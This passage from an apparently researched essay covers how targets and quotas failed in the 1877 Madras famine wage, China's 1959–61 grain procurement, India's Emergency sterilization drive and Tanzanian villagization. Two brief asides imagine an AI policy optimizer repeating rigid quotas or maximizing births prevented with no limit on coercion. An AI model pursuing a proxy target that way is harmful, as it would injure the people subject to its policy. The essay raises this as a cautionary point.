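The wage was calculated to feed only the worker, but laborers shared their food with children too young to work. Many also received nothing for Sundays. After Cornish's protest, Temple agreed that young children needed an allowance and said he had always intended to pay for Sundays. The table gives weekly pay in annas, calculated from the daily rates in Cornish's reply.

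| Household | Old scale, six days | Reduced scale, six days | Reduced scale with Sundays and child allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single man | 12 | 9 | 10½ |
| Couple with two working children and two under seven | 33 | 25½ | 33¼ |

The changes eliminated the saving on a large family, while a single man still lost an eighth of his pay. An engineer on one embankment told Cornish that he was spending about as much per head as before.

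### Judging hunger by eye

Temple wanted to settle the dispute by inspecting laborers. He reported that he had seen thousands and that, with very few exceptions, they looked as healthy as in ordinary years. Townsend inspected about 35,000 and largely agreed.

Cornish objected that two inspectors visiting the same works might see different people, because laborers who fell ill left and others took their places. Starving people could also seem to gain flesh when they were swelling with fluid. He wrote that a proper test would weigh the same individuals every week for several months and record their pulse, strength and anemia.

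A gang could also look worse because well-fed people had left, even if no one still in it had grown thinner. W. H. Glenny, an official in Bellary district, at first thought this was all that had happened when the wage fell. In April he agreed that laborers in one area had grown thinner, and he raised their pay before receiving permission.

Cornish also pointed to the number of people receiving each kind of relief. Between early February and late March, the number on relief works fell from 907,316 to 662,195. During March, the number too weak to work and receiving cooked food rose from 38,163 to 99,113. These figures fit his claim that the wage was weakening people, but worsening famine could also have caused the March rise.

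In mid-April, Temple denied that laborers were weakening on the works and having to move to relief camps. On April 24, he inspected a gang at Goondacul with Cornish and picked out 41 of its 180 men as unfit for work. Of these, 29 had been in the gangs for two to five months. On a visit in February, Temple's own surgeon had called the Goondacul gangs the best he had seen.

### Deaths in the relief camps

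Cornish reported 1,971 deaths over ten weeks in the Madras camps, which held 11,005 people on average. That is an annual death rate of about 931 per 1,000. In May the rate in Salem district's camps reached 1,388 per 1,000, which was possible because new arrivals kept replacing the dead.

These rates cannot show whether the laborers' wage was adequate or whether the camps themselves killed people. Cornish thought most of the dead had arrived beyond recovery, because long starvation had left their bowels too damaged to absorb food. He found the camps largely free of cholera, though it caused some deaths in one Salem camp and also struck gangs on the works. Admissions also affected the rate. It fell to 471 per 1,000 in the Madras camps in May, which Cornish attributed mainly to the arrival of able-bodied people.

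Temple argued that camp inmates had never worked for relief wages, so their deaths were not evidence about the wage. Digby replied that thousands had moved from the works to the camps, but he gave no exact count.

In Cornish's figures from the death registers, mortality in six famine districts in December and January was roughly 2.7 to 6.5 times its usual level. Those deaths came before the wage cut, so Temple's scale did not cause them. The registers also missed many deaths. At Royachoti, more starving people died in the relief shed in March than the register recorded for the whole town.

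### Raising the ration

Most of the district reports that Digby reprints from Madras opposed the lower wage. On May 22 the Madras government abolished it and gave all relief laborers the price of a pound of grain plus a whole anna. The wage was still based on one pound, but laborers had more cash to add to it. They still had to do at least half the standard task, adjusted for their physical capacity. The order also put nursing mothers on a man's wage.

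Camp diets changed separately. By early April the government had approved Cornish's recommendation of a pound and a quarter of grain for adults, with pulses and vegetables. Two surgeons-general who inspected camps near Madras city that spring found the diet too small for people weakened by famine. On their advice, the government adopted a pound and a half of rice, with pulses, vegetables and some meat or fish.

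The lower wage lasted sixteen weeks, whereas complaints about Andover's workhouse took about two years to bring down the commission. Cornish worked inside the administration and could protest without being asked. He could also cite earlier diet studies against Temple's figure. The Madras government had accepted the cut reluctantly and ordered regular reports on its effects. The Government of India eventually left the decision to Madras.

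Laborers had less influence. In Bombay Presidency, which also cut wages, they refused to work, held mass meetings and sent telegrams as far as Parliament. The table of contents in Digby's first volume calls their appeal "unheeded".

Temple became governor of Bombay and kept defending the ration. Officers there reported that laborers stayed healthy on the lower scale, but several thought many of the laborers had other resources. Officials also gave extra money to young children and nursing mothers. According to Digby, no more than a tenth of Bombay's relief workers were ever on the lower scale.

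Bombay also reduced its prison diets in July 1877, cutting the grain ration for hard labor from 24 ounces to 20. A December *Times of India* article, reprinted by Digby, reported a death rate above 96 per 1,000 at one large prison. The rate at the Bombay House of Correction had been 19.5 in 1876. The article does not say that these were the same prison, and many new prisoners had arrived weak from famine, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the smaller ration.

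### Counting the dead

In March 1878 officials recounted the population of fifteen famine-stricken subdistricts of Madras and found 536,281 fewer people than in 1871. They put the shortfall at 755,504 by assuming that the population would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year.

Sir Michael Kennedy, who reviewed the figures for the Government of India, assumed much slower population growth. He attributed about 350,000 of the missing to migration and many of the remaining deaths to cholera, smallpox and fever. That left 68,290 people, less than a tenth of the official table's shortfall.

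Kennedy's figure was calculated as if epidemic deaths were separate from the famine, although Cornish observed that people weakened by bad food readily fell victim to cholera and smallpox. Kennedy also inferred heavy migration partly because more men than women were missing. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* notes that Cornish, who had run the earlier Madras census, thought its enumerators had undercounted women. If the 1878 count was more complete, comparing the two would have understated the loss of women and made male migration look more important than it was.

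Digby concluded in 1878 that the evidence could not yet support a total death toll. The government's Famine Commission later estimated a loss of about 5,850,000 people for the famine as a whole. According to Hansard, the Secretary of State for India told Parliament in 1897 that this figure includes the fall in births. The estimate does not separate out the deaths caused by the lower wage.

Temple and Cornish both gave evidence to the commission, which reported in 1880. Hall-Matthews argues that in the years before the Indian Famine Codes, the standing rules for relief, ideological opposition to laissez-faire received little attention, while specific empirical criticisms had more effect. Cornish's protest was empirical. He accepted the aim of feeding people with as few deaths and as little spending as possible, but disputed the quantity of food. The government issued a provisional code in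 1883. Officials used it to organize relief in the famine of 1896–97, but many people still died, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian famine of 1896–1897*.

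## Grain quotas and famine in China, 1959–1961

In the late 1950s, the Chinese government decided how much grain each district should hand over, and villagers lived on what was left. When the harvest fell in 1959, many districts had to deliver grain that their people needed to survive the winter.

The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to speed up Chinese industry and farming. The government merged farms into about 24,000 communes averaging 5,000 households, according to *Grain Exports and the Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019). Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not store grain at home, trade it or move away. The state could easily count and collect the grain in communal depots, an extreme case of what James Scott calls legibility.

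Estimates of the death toll vary widely. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites figures of 16.5 million from Ansley Coale in 1981, 30 million from Judith Banister in 1987 and 45 million from Frank Dikötter in 2010. The lowest figure is probably close to a minimum. Taking 1957 as a normal year, Kasahara and Li count 15.7 million extra deaths in the records of 1,803 rural counties alone, and the government had reason to understate the number. The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) describes the Communist Party as still coy about the famine half a century later.

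### How the state set a quota

A 1956 policy known as the Three Fix laid down the method. Officials forecast a collective's harvest from its past harvests, then estimated how much grain its people needed for food and seed. The state took the difference:

quota = expected harvest − estimated local need

Villagers therefore kept:

grain kept = actual harvest − quota = estimated local need − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

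Meng and colleagues call the difference in brackets the production gap. If a harvest came in 10 tons below the forecast, the state still collected the same amount of grain, so the villagers had 10 tons less to eat.

The forecasts were also out of date. The central government set quotas at the start of the year, and provinces divided theirs among prefectures, which divided theirs among counties. Officials collected the grain in October and November. They measured the harvest only afterward and often needed more than a year to verify it, so a quota usually rested on a harvest from at least two years earlier.

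Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain. Region A normally harvests 200 and Region B 120, and the quotas leave each with 110. Output then falls by 20% in both.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 100 | 100 |
| Normal harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Fixed quota | 90 | 10 |
| Kept in a normal year | 110 | 110 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 160 | 96 |
| Kept under the fixed quota | **70** | **86** |
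| Kept if the state took its usual percentage of the actual harvest | 88 | 88 |

After a 20% fall in the harvest, Region A still grows 60% more grain than it needs, while Region B grows slightly less than it needs. People in A nevertheless go hungrier, because the quotas would have left each region only 10 units more than it needed in a normal year, and the fall reduces A's harvest by 40 units but B's by only 24. For both regions to have enough grain in such a year under fixed quotas, A could hand over at most 60 units, and B would need 4 units from outside.

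The two regions in this example harvest 256 units of grain and need 200, so a state that waited to see the harvest could feed both and still take 56. Meng and colleagues use a similar example in which a city receives the same amount of grain in good and bad years, so the farming regions absorb the whole shortfall.

An AI policy optimizer that set fixed quotas from the same forecast would have the same problem, as would one that set the one-pound ration in Madras.

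### Deaths in the more productive provinces

If quotas worked this way, deaths should have risen most where farms were most productive. Meng and colleagues tested this in 19 provinces that held 77% of China's population. They did not trust the harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated those harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors affected output in other years. The factors explained 93% of the variation in output.

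In ordinary years, mortality was not clearly higher or lower in provinces that grew more grain per person. In the famine years, a province with 10% more grain per person had about 1.4% more deaths. Meng and colleagues called this a reversal of a "typically negative correlation" in a 2010 working paper with almost the same title. The 2015 results support a weaker claim, that grain production and mortality were positively correlated during the famine but normally had no clear correlation.

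Death records can be wrong too, so the researchers also used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year in 511 counties. Counties with good natural conditions for grain had unusually few survivors born in the years around the famine.

Other county data make the link between productivity and famine less certain. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) was designed to study political purges, not to test this link, but it includes grain output per person as a control. Death rates during the Leap did not rise significantly more in counties with higher output, and those counties were less likely to run short of grain.

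The evidence that quotas were rigid is stronger. In ordinary years, the share of grain a county kept responded to the current harvest. Kasahara and Li find that during the Leap, this share followed the harvest of two years earlier and no longer responded clearly to the current one. Quotas stayed somewhat more flexible near railways, perhaps because officials could check reports of a shortage more easily there.

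To estimate how many deaths the rigid quotas caused, Meng and colleagues forecast each province's harvest roughly as a planner might have, by extending the recent trend from output two years earlier. They then compared death rates at different gaps between forecast and actual harvests, and calculated how many people would have died if every gap had been zero. On this basis, inflexible procurement explains 32–43% of famine deaths, which is more than five million people even by the lowest estimate of the death toll.

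The researchers describe the calculation as crude. It combines deaths from excessive collection with deaths from late relief, and it leaves out the effect on cities, which would have received less grain under flexible quotas. The actual quotas were also not completely rigid. In the famine years, each additional kilogram of production gap per person reduced the grain kept by about 0.7 kilograms, rather than the full kilogram the formula implies.

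### Whether the villages had enough food on average

Meng and colleagues also argue that a famine on this scale required unequal distribution, because the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. They estimate that the 1959 harvest left villagers an average of 2,329 calories a day after procurement, almost three times the 804 they consider necessary for survival.

This comparison makes food look more plentiful than it was, because the 2,329 calories include grain that villagers needed for seed and 804 is a very low requirement. In a 2017 draft of their study, *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li found that death rates rose sharply once a county's average fell below 1,800 calories. Their 2019 version puts the average across counties at about 1,770 during the Leap. He and Wu report that counties kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person on average in the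 famine years, or about 1,620 calories a day.

Food may therefore have been short on average as well as badly distributed. A shortage would not excuse the quota system, because a country with less food to spare has more need to adjust its quotas when a harvest fails.

### False reports up the hierarchy

Local leaders knew more about their harvests than the central government did, and they had reasons both to understate and to overstate them. Some underreported so that they could keep grain for their villages or themselves, a practice that newspapers in the late 1950s listed among "ten evils". Others overreported to look successful or avoid trouble.

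Meng and colleagues point out that fixing quotas in advance had a benefit. If the current harvest does not affect the current quota, a local leader gains nothing this year by pretending the harvest was poor. But a leader whose village is starving can't get the quota reduced by saying so.

During the Leap, according to He and Wu, officials competed to announce exaggerated record yields, known as "satellites", which the party newspaper *People's Daily* celebrated in hundreds of articles. Reported national output was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959. Small exaggerations at each level can produce errors of this size. If officials in the commune, county, prefecture and province each add 17% to the figure they receive, the national total ends up 87% too high.

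The claims affected how much grain the state took because the government told officials to collect 80–90% of the surplus, which they had to calculate from reported output. In the two-region example, suppose officials overstate the normal harvest by 10% and the state raises the quotas to match. After the 20% fall, Region A keeps 50 units instead of 70 and Region B keeps 74 instead of 86, so the region with the larger harvest loses more grain from the same percentage overstatement.

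When collectors could not find the grain that officials had reported, the officials accused farmers of hiding it. They had homes searched, detained heads of households and withheld rations. Some villages had hidden grain in the past, so an empty depot could look like proof of hoarding when the real cause was a false report.

China's leaders had been warned. In 1957, Mao told party members not to repeat what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants. In July 1959, months before that autumn's collection, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Many of his colleagues did not believe that production had fallen, and others blamed any decline on weak enforcement of collective farming.

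China's leaders had few other ways to hear bad news. A committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year. Political purges in 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians who could have checked the reports.

### Fear and promotion

Those purges, known as the Anti-Rightist Campaign, punished nearly half a million people, many of whom had criticized party policy when Mao invited them to. Researchers He and Wu collected victim counts for 1,389 counties to see whether officials who survived the purge behaved differently where it had been harsher.

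A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per 1,000, compared with 26 in the other county. This difference is real but accounts for only a small part of the disaster. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to announce record yields, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Two earlier campaigns of repression that were unrelated to grain policy show no similar effects.

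A second comparison, between counties on either side of a civil war front, supports the same conclusion. Counties that the Communists captured later had more purge victims and more deaths in 1960. The comparison assumes that late capture raised deaths only through the purge. But Meng and colleagues cite research that found that provinces captured late tended to have more zealous leaders, which could have raised deaths in other ways.

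Ambition might have had the same effect as fear. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee had more to gain than full members by impressing Mao, because they could still be promoted to full membership. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternate members than under full members, and attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to this difference.

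That estimate is no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared members ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, who should have been similar in other respects. The difference in procurement between alternate and full members was three times as large near the cutoff as it was across all members. This supports the idea that career incentives mattered, but it does not make the estimate of deaths reliable.

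The problem also affects the work of Meng and colleagues, who used purge data from Kung and Chen as one of five political controls. Their estimate without political controls, 42.6% of deaths, does not use those data.

### Rival explanations

The government blamed bad weather. Historians and economists have also blamed the communal kitchens, the transfer of labor from farming to industry, grain exports and political terror. Kasahara and Li simulated how excess deaths in 1960 would have changed if particular conditions in 1959 had been the same as in 1957.

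| Condition restored to its 1957 level | Fall in excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of output that the state took | 61% |
| Farm output | 45% |
| Way that procurement responded to current and past harvests | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The effects add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Bad weather reduced output, for example, and exports were part of procurement. The 27% is the closest equivalent to the 32–43% that Meng and colleagues attribute to inflexible quotas. It is lower partly because the 1957 system was not fully flexible either.

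Moving labor and land out of farming helps explain why the harvest fell. The area sown with grain per person fell by about 15% between 1957 and 1959, and Kasahara and Li attribute much of the fall in output to this. The smaller harvest only partly explains why so many people starved, because the state also took more of it, collecting 64 million tons of grain in 1959, up from 46 million in 1957.

Communal kitchens probably made matters worse. Survivors remember large free meals until the food suddenly ran out, and families had no stores of their own. But the kitchens do not explain why productive provinces suffered more, because participation was if anything lower there, according to Meng and colleagues. Neither they nor Kasahara and Li estimate how many deaths the kitchens caused.

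Grain exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959, to pay for industrial equipment and Soviet loans. Kasahara and Li calculate that the 9.6 million tons exported over three years could have fed at least 16.7 million people for that whole period. The 15% in the table is smaller than this suggests because the simulation cancels only the increase in exports since 1957. They also find that the government could have reduced excess deaths by 6% without cutting exports, by exempting the hungriest fifth of counties from export deliveries and taking more from the rest.

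### What the plan promised the countryside

This was a system for extracting grain, so its failure is arguably weak evidence about welfare programs. The state used the grain to feed cities, supply industry, pay for imports and build up reserves. Urban rations seldom fell below subsistence, even while villagers were starving.

But the formula was also supposed to leave villages enough food and seed. The government had come to power promising to end famine, and had sent help in some earlier shortages. According to accounts cited by Meng and colleagues, many peasants and local leaders expected it to replenish their grain if they ran out. Some delivered their quotas partly because of this expectation and partly because they feared punishment. The state also put 4–5 million tons of grain a year into reserve against natural disasters. Once it had banned private grain stores and grain markets, villagers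 had no other protection against shortages.

The quota was both a tax on the villages and the rule that set their food ration. Deliveries counted for more than the ration. Officials could weigh the grain delivered, and they had reason to fear missing their targets. Planners only estimated how much food the villagers needed and subtracted that amount from a forecast, and nobody had to show that the food was there after collection.

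Relief came too late for most of the victims. Mortality peaked in early 1960, a few months after the autumn collection, but the government did not begin a systematic response until that summer. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down 30 million tons of reserves and became a net importer. Those reserves were about three times the total exports of the previous three years.

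The government largely kept the quota system after the famine but took much less grain. Procurement fell from almost 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and stayed below 20% for the next two decades. Meng and colleagues suggest that policymakers may have understood the danger of a rigid quota, since taking less left villages with more grain to spare when a forecast was wrong.

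## Sterilization targets in India, 1975–1977

In 1976–77 the Indian government carried out more than eight million sterilizations, most of them on men. Its stated purpose was to reduce poverty. Like China's grain planners, it gave every level of the administration a target to meet.

India had started the world's first state program to limit population growth in 1951. Its planners came to believe that high birth rates kept poor countries poor, and a study commissioned by the World Bank reinforced this idea in the 1950s. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), the historian Rebecca Williams describes family planning as a technocratic fix for poverty. From 1966–67, the central government gave each state yearly targets for each method of contraception and paid people who accepted sterilization. Research cited in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) found that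 sterilizations rose when payments were large or harvests were small. So some people were probably agreeing because they needed the money, even before the government used force.

In June 1975, after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. She jailed opponents and censored the press. In February 1976 her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made family planning the centerpiece of his own development program. That April the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a population policy that allowed states to make sterilization compulsory.

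### From a national number to a teacher's quota

The central government set a target for reducing the birth rate, worked out how much contraception this would require, and divided the total among the states. Pelras and Renk could not find the exact formula, but it included population, female literacy, economic development and past performance.

Many states then raised their own targets to impress Sanjay Gandhi. Bihar's target rose from 300,000 to 600,000, and Uttar Pradesh's from 400,000 to 1.5 million. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a study based on the records of a later official inquiry, puts the overall increase at almost 112%. That implies a combined target of about nine million, which the states narrowly missed.

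The table compares results with the original central targets. The figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament.

| | 1975–76 target | 1975–76 result | 1976–77 target | 1976–77 result | 1976–77 result as % of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 11,200 | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
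| Haryana | 74,300 | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 163,800 | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 175,000 | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Kerala | 148,400 | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

Haryana missed its sterilization quota in the first year, then performed more than four times its quota in the second, although the central government had lowered it. The states with the largest overshoots were mostly near Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi had the most influence.

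Andhra Pradesh, for example, turned its sterilization target into quotas for individual employees. The state raised the target from 400,000 to 600,000 and divided it among 22 districts. Each primary health center had to produce 75 cases a month and each teaching hospital 300. A health visitor had to bring in 100 people over ten months, an auxiliary nurse-midwife 50, and a teacher or lecturer 20 a year.

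Other states also assigned the work to people with no medical role. Bihar enlisted school inspectors, supply inspectors and municipal staff, and some states gave quotas to police officers and tax collectors. In Assam, staff outside the health service had to find about 83 people a month, while health workers had to find 25.

### Pressure on officials and the public

Uttar Pradesh made recruiting people for sterilization part of every government servant's duties and allowed departments to stop the pay of anyone who failed. Bihar stopped the salaries of primary school teachers who missed their targets. Assam ordered the dismissal of education staff in the program who underperformed. In Rajasthan, officials agreed to base district officers' promotion reports on the program's results in their areas.

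Government employees also had to undergo the operation themselves. Haryana told eligible employees with three or more children to do so by October 31, 1976, and the rest by the end of the year.

Officials with quotas often controlled something other people needed. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy instead of a fine or jail. Contractors threatened to withhold laborers' daily wages if they refused sterilization, and teachers threatened to lower pupils' grades if their parents refused.

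Governments also imposed similar conditions formally. According to Scott's *Gender and Power*, the deputy health minister told parliament in August 1976 that people who had too many children or refused sterilization could lose loans, housing, land, free medical treatment and help with school fees. Some authorities also denied them ration cards. Singh and Vincent (2026) add in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* that people had to show sterilization certificates to get irrigation.

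England's workhouse test attached a harsh condition to relief to find out who needed it. Indian officials made aid conditional on sterilization because they wanted the sterilizations themselves. Losing a ration card put far more pressure on poor families, who might go hungry without one, than on families who could afford market prices.

The targets also favored quick operations. A man could go home on the day of his vasectomy. A tubectomy, the equivalent operation for women, required abdominal surgery and four days to a week in hospital. Temporary camps therefore concentrated on vasectomies, which made up 6.2 million of the year's sterilizations. At two busy railway stations in Bombay, staff stopped young men as they got off trains and sterilized those without a card proving they had already had the operation. In September 1976 officials recorded 1.7 million sterilizations nationwide, or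 about 57,000 a day, and rushed operations counted toward the quota as much as careful ones.

### Why the count rose without serving the aim

A sterilization reduces the birth rate only if the couple would otherwise have had more children. If a teacher recruits 20 young couples who would each have had two more children, the operations prevent 40 births. If the teacher instead recruits 20 couples in their late forties, the operations may prevent none. The teacher meets the quota either way, and the older couples may be easier to persuade because they are unlikely to have more children anyway.

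The central government offered larger cash payments for sterilization to people with fewer children. A person with two children was offered 150 rupees, one with three was offered 100, and one with four or more was offered 70. But every operation counted equally toward an official's quota, regardless of how many children the person had.

Haryana refused to exempt employees from sterilization even if they used condoms or their wives had an intrauterine device. Sterilizing these men raised the state's total but prevented few additional births.

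Officials were not supposed to sterilize unmarried people, people over 55 or people with fewer than two children. But after riots in Muzaffarnagar, Uttar Pradesh, in October 1976, the police rounded up "volunteers," including two men over 75 and two boys under 18. A doctor later testified that civil officers "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors" to operating on ineligible people.

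Pelras and Renk cite 110,701 reports of officials forcing ineligible people to be sterilized, about 1.4% of the year's sterilizations. Even if the true number was several times higher, most of the people sterilized met the official criteria. But those criteria also admitted couples who already had all the children they wanted. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo was struck that people in Delhi who described their sterilizations never mentioned whether they had wanted more children. Scott takes this as evidence that the campaign had nothing to do with family planning. It could also mean that many of these people had finished having children.

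Singh and Vincent compared families in districts where the sterilization campaign was more and less intense, and found no evidence that it reduced fertility on average. They could not rule out a fall that was the same in every district, but if the extra sterilizations had prevented many births, fertility should have fallen further where the campaign was most intense.

Some of the reported operations may also never have happened, just as some of China's reported grain never existed. Singh and Vincent think exaggeration was limited, partly because district figures match the state totals. That match is weak evidence, because both sets of figures could contain the same false local reports.

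The campaign is a clear example of Goodhart's law, but a better proxy would not have made it humane. An AI policy optimizer set to maximize births prevented, with no limit on coercion, would target young couples with few children instead of old men, and those couples would lose the most from a forced operation.

### The Shah Commission's findings

The government that replaced Gandhi's in 1977 appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. His commission's final report reached parliament in August 1978. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the commission received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Pelras and Renk give figures of 1,690 deaths and 9,566 complaints of compulsion from the same inquiry.

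The higher figure is about one death per 6,000 operations over the two years. It includes only reported deaths, so the true rate may have been higher.

The commission also investigated a police raid on Uttawar, a village in Haryana where about 800 people had refused to cooperate. Residents had asked officials to wait until after the harvest. Officials cut off electricity in the area and registered false firearms cases against villagers. In late 1976 armed police surrounded the village and sent about 180 people for vasectomies. One man told the commission that he had only one child, and that the doctor refused to operate until the police intervened. The commission concluded that officials had planned the raid because the villagers would not submit.

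The Home Ministry's 2025 answer to a member of parliament did not address whether government records distinguish forced from voluntary sterilizations or whether victims received compensation, though the member had asked about both.

### The argument that persuasion was too slow

Singh defended the policy in April 1976 by saying the country could not wait for education and economic development to lower fertility. In a passage reprinted in *Getting family planning and population back on track*, he argued that population growth was slowing development and called for a "direct assault" on the problem. Earlier that year, Gandhi had warned that India's population would double in 28 years.

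Some evidence supported them. India's birth rate was about 41 per 1,000 in 1951 and had barely changed by 1971, according to *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*. But in 1975–76, before the April policy, the states together exceeded their sterilization target by almost 6%. Part of that year fell within the Emergency, so pressure may have contributed.

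Under censorship, with opposition leaders in jail, people had few safe ways to object. Men avoided markets, buses and government offices, and some villagers slept in their fields. The drive stopped in January 1977, about nine months after Singh's announcement, when Gandhi unexpectedly called an election. She expected the divided opposition to lose, but it united and campaigned against the sterilizations, and some of her allies apologized for them.

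In the March 1977 election, Gandhi's Congress party lost every seat in Delhi, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, but gained seats in southern states such as Kerala and Tamil Nadu. This fits where coercion was heaviest, although northern voters may also have been reacting to other abuses, such as slum clearances and arrests.

Indian women had about five children each on average in the early 1970s and about two by 2019–21. Most of this decline came after the government had stopped sterilizing people by force. This timing undermines the claim that India had no alternative to compulsion, though it doesn't prove that purely voluntary methods would have been enough, because later governments kept using payments and targets.

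### Distrust of later health services

India launched its national immunization program in 1978, one year after the sterilization campaign ended. The same ministry ran both, and some of the health workers who had pressed people to be sterilized now had to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. During a polio outbreak in 2002, a rumor spread that the vaccine was secretly meant to sterilize children.

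Pelras and Renk measured how much the campaign reduced the use of health services soon afterward. They calculated each state's coercion intensity as:

intensity = (sterilizations in 1976–77 − central target) / central target

Haryana scores about 3.3 and Kerala slightly below zero. The study used a 1982 survey of rural families in 16 states to compare children born before and after April 1976, including siblings, and to check whether the gap was wider where coercion had been more intense. In a state that performed twice its target number of sterilizations, children born afterward were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine than they would have been in a state that only met its target.

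For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the drop was 34%, but that estimate is less certain because, when the researchers compared siblings, a difference this large had about a 22% chance of arising even if the campaign had no effect. They did not measure trust directly, but families living closer to rural hospitals reacted more strongly, which suggests fear of the health service more than lack of access to it.

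*Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) looks for effects of the campaign four decades later. States where the campaign was harsher might have had low vaccination rates anyway, so Sur used the distance from Delhi to each state capital to predict the campaign's intensity. An average increase in sterilizations lowered the share of recommended vaccines that young children had received by about 8 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 32%. Mothers in harder-hit states were also more likely to give birth at home and less likely to attend checkups during pregnancy.

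Distance from Delhi did not predict sterilizations in 1975–76, which supports Sur's method. But states near Delhi differ from distant ones in other ways that could affect vaccination, so the earlier comparison of siblings is more convincing.

Singh and Vincent used police records from 199 districts between 1972 and 2013 to estimate that murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% in districts with above-average coercion, relative to the others. They suggest that humiliation and threatened masculinity changed how men behaved and what they taught their sons. The data cannot show this directly, and the rise in reported rapes may partly reflect greater willingness to go to the police.

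### Targets after 1977

The new government renamed the Ministry of Health and Family Planning the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, but yearly targets lasted until 1996. *Disappearing male sterilization in India* (Salve and Shekhar, 2023) links the end of the targets to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which endorsed free choice of contraception. Officials later set "expected levels of achievement" instead, a phrase that Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* calls Orwellian.

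After the Emergency the program shifted to women. In the 2015–16 national family health survey, female sterilization stood at 36% and male sterilization at 0.3%, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. More than 700 people died after sterilizations between 2009 and 2012. In 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at a camp in an abandoned hospital in Chhattisgarh. India's Supreme Court later ordered all sterilization camps to close. In a judgment quoted in *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, it also warned that incentives make the poorest people "the easiest targets of coercion".

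Penalties for missing sterilization quotas have also reappeared. In February 2020, officials withdrew an order that let them suspend the pay of health workers who missed their targets, after critics compared it to the Emergency.

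## Forced village resettlement in Tanzania, 1973–1976

In the mid-1970s the Tanzanian government moved millions of farming families into new villages, often by force. As in India, officials turned to compulsion after years of relying mainly on persuasion and incentives. The government said the program was meant to help the villagers, which makes it a closer parallel to welfare policy than China's grain quotas are.

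### What the villages were for

According to *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025), Tanzania had about 12 million people in 1967, spread over nearly a million square kilometers, and almost 95% of them lived in rural areas. Most lived in scattered hamlets, each too small to support a school or clinic. President Julius Nyerere wanted families to live close enough to share schools, clinics and a clean water supply. He also wanted them to farm together with modern methods and use the surplus to help pay for these services. He called the idea ujamaa, Swahili for roughly "familyhood".

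Nyerere insisted at first that people had to choose village life for themselves. "No-one can be forced into an ujamaa village", he wrote in a 1968 policy paper quoted in Coulson's *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (1975). He added that if 20 people discussed the idea and only seven agreed, the village should start with those seven.

From 1969, government departments directed as many projects as they could to ujamaa villages, and staff promised services to any group willing to call itself an ujamaa village. Coulson argues that this broke any link between how much a village produced and how much aid it received. *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania* (Johnston 1989) reports that some local officials created "signposted" villages overnight to show that ujamaa was growing in their areas.

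In September 1973 Nyerere told his party that nearly 15% of the population lived in ujamaa villages. *Villagers, Villages, and the State in Modern Tanzania* (Abrahams, 1985) notes that the share was highest in regions such as Dodoma and Mtwara, where officials had already forced people to move. It was 3% or less in several regions that kept resettlement voluntary. Many villages broke up after leaders stole or mismanaged their funds, and most members still attended mainly to their own family plots.

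### The order of November 1973

On November 6, 1973, Nyerere announced that living in villages was now compulsory and gave officials until the end of 1976 to carry out the order. Some accounts date compulsion earlier, to the end of 1969 (Carlitz and colleagues) or 1972 (African Arguments' *Tanzania*, 2020), probably because several regions had forced people to move before the national order. In Dodoma, for example, the government moved over 30,000 families into 190 villages in 1971.

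A 1972 reform had also sent many of the government's most able staff to the regions, where organizing these moves became one of their main tasks. The American consultancy McKinsey trained some of them in management. One official, quoted by Johnston, called the creation of planned villages part of a "more development-based management function" and blamed the peasants' problems on their "traditional outlook and unwillingness to accept change".

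As resettlement spread, the government gave up most collective farming, and the policy became mainly about where people lived. Michael Lofchie's *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania* (1978) reports that systematic efforts at collective production ended during 1975 and may have stopped informally in late 1974.

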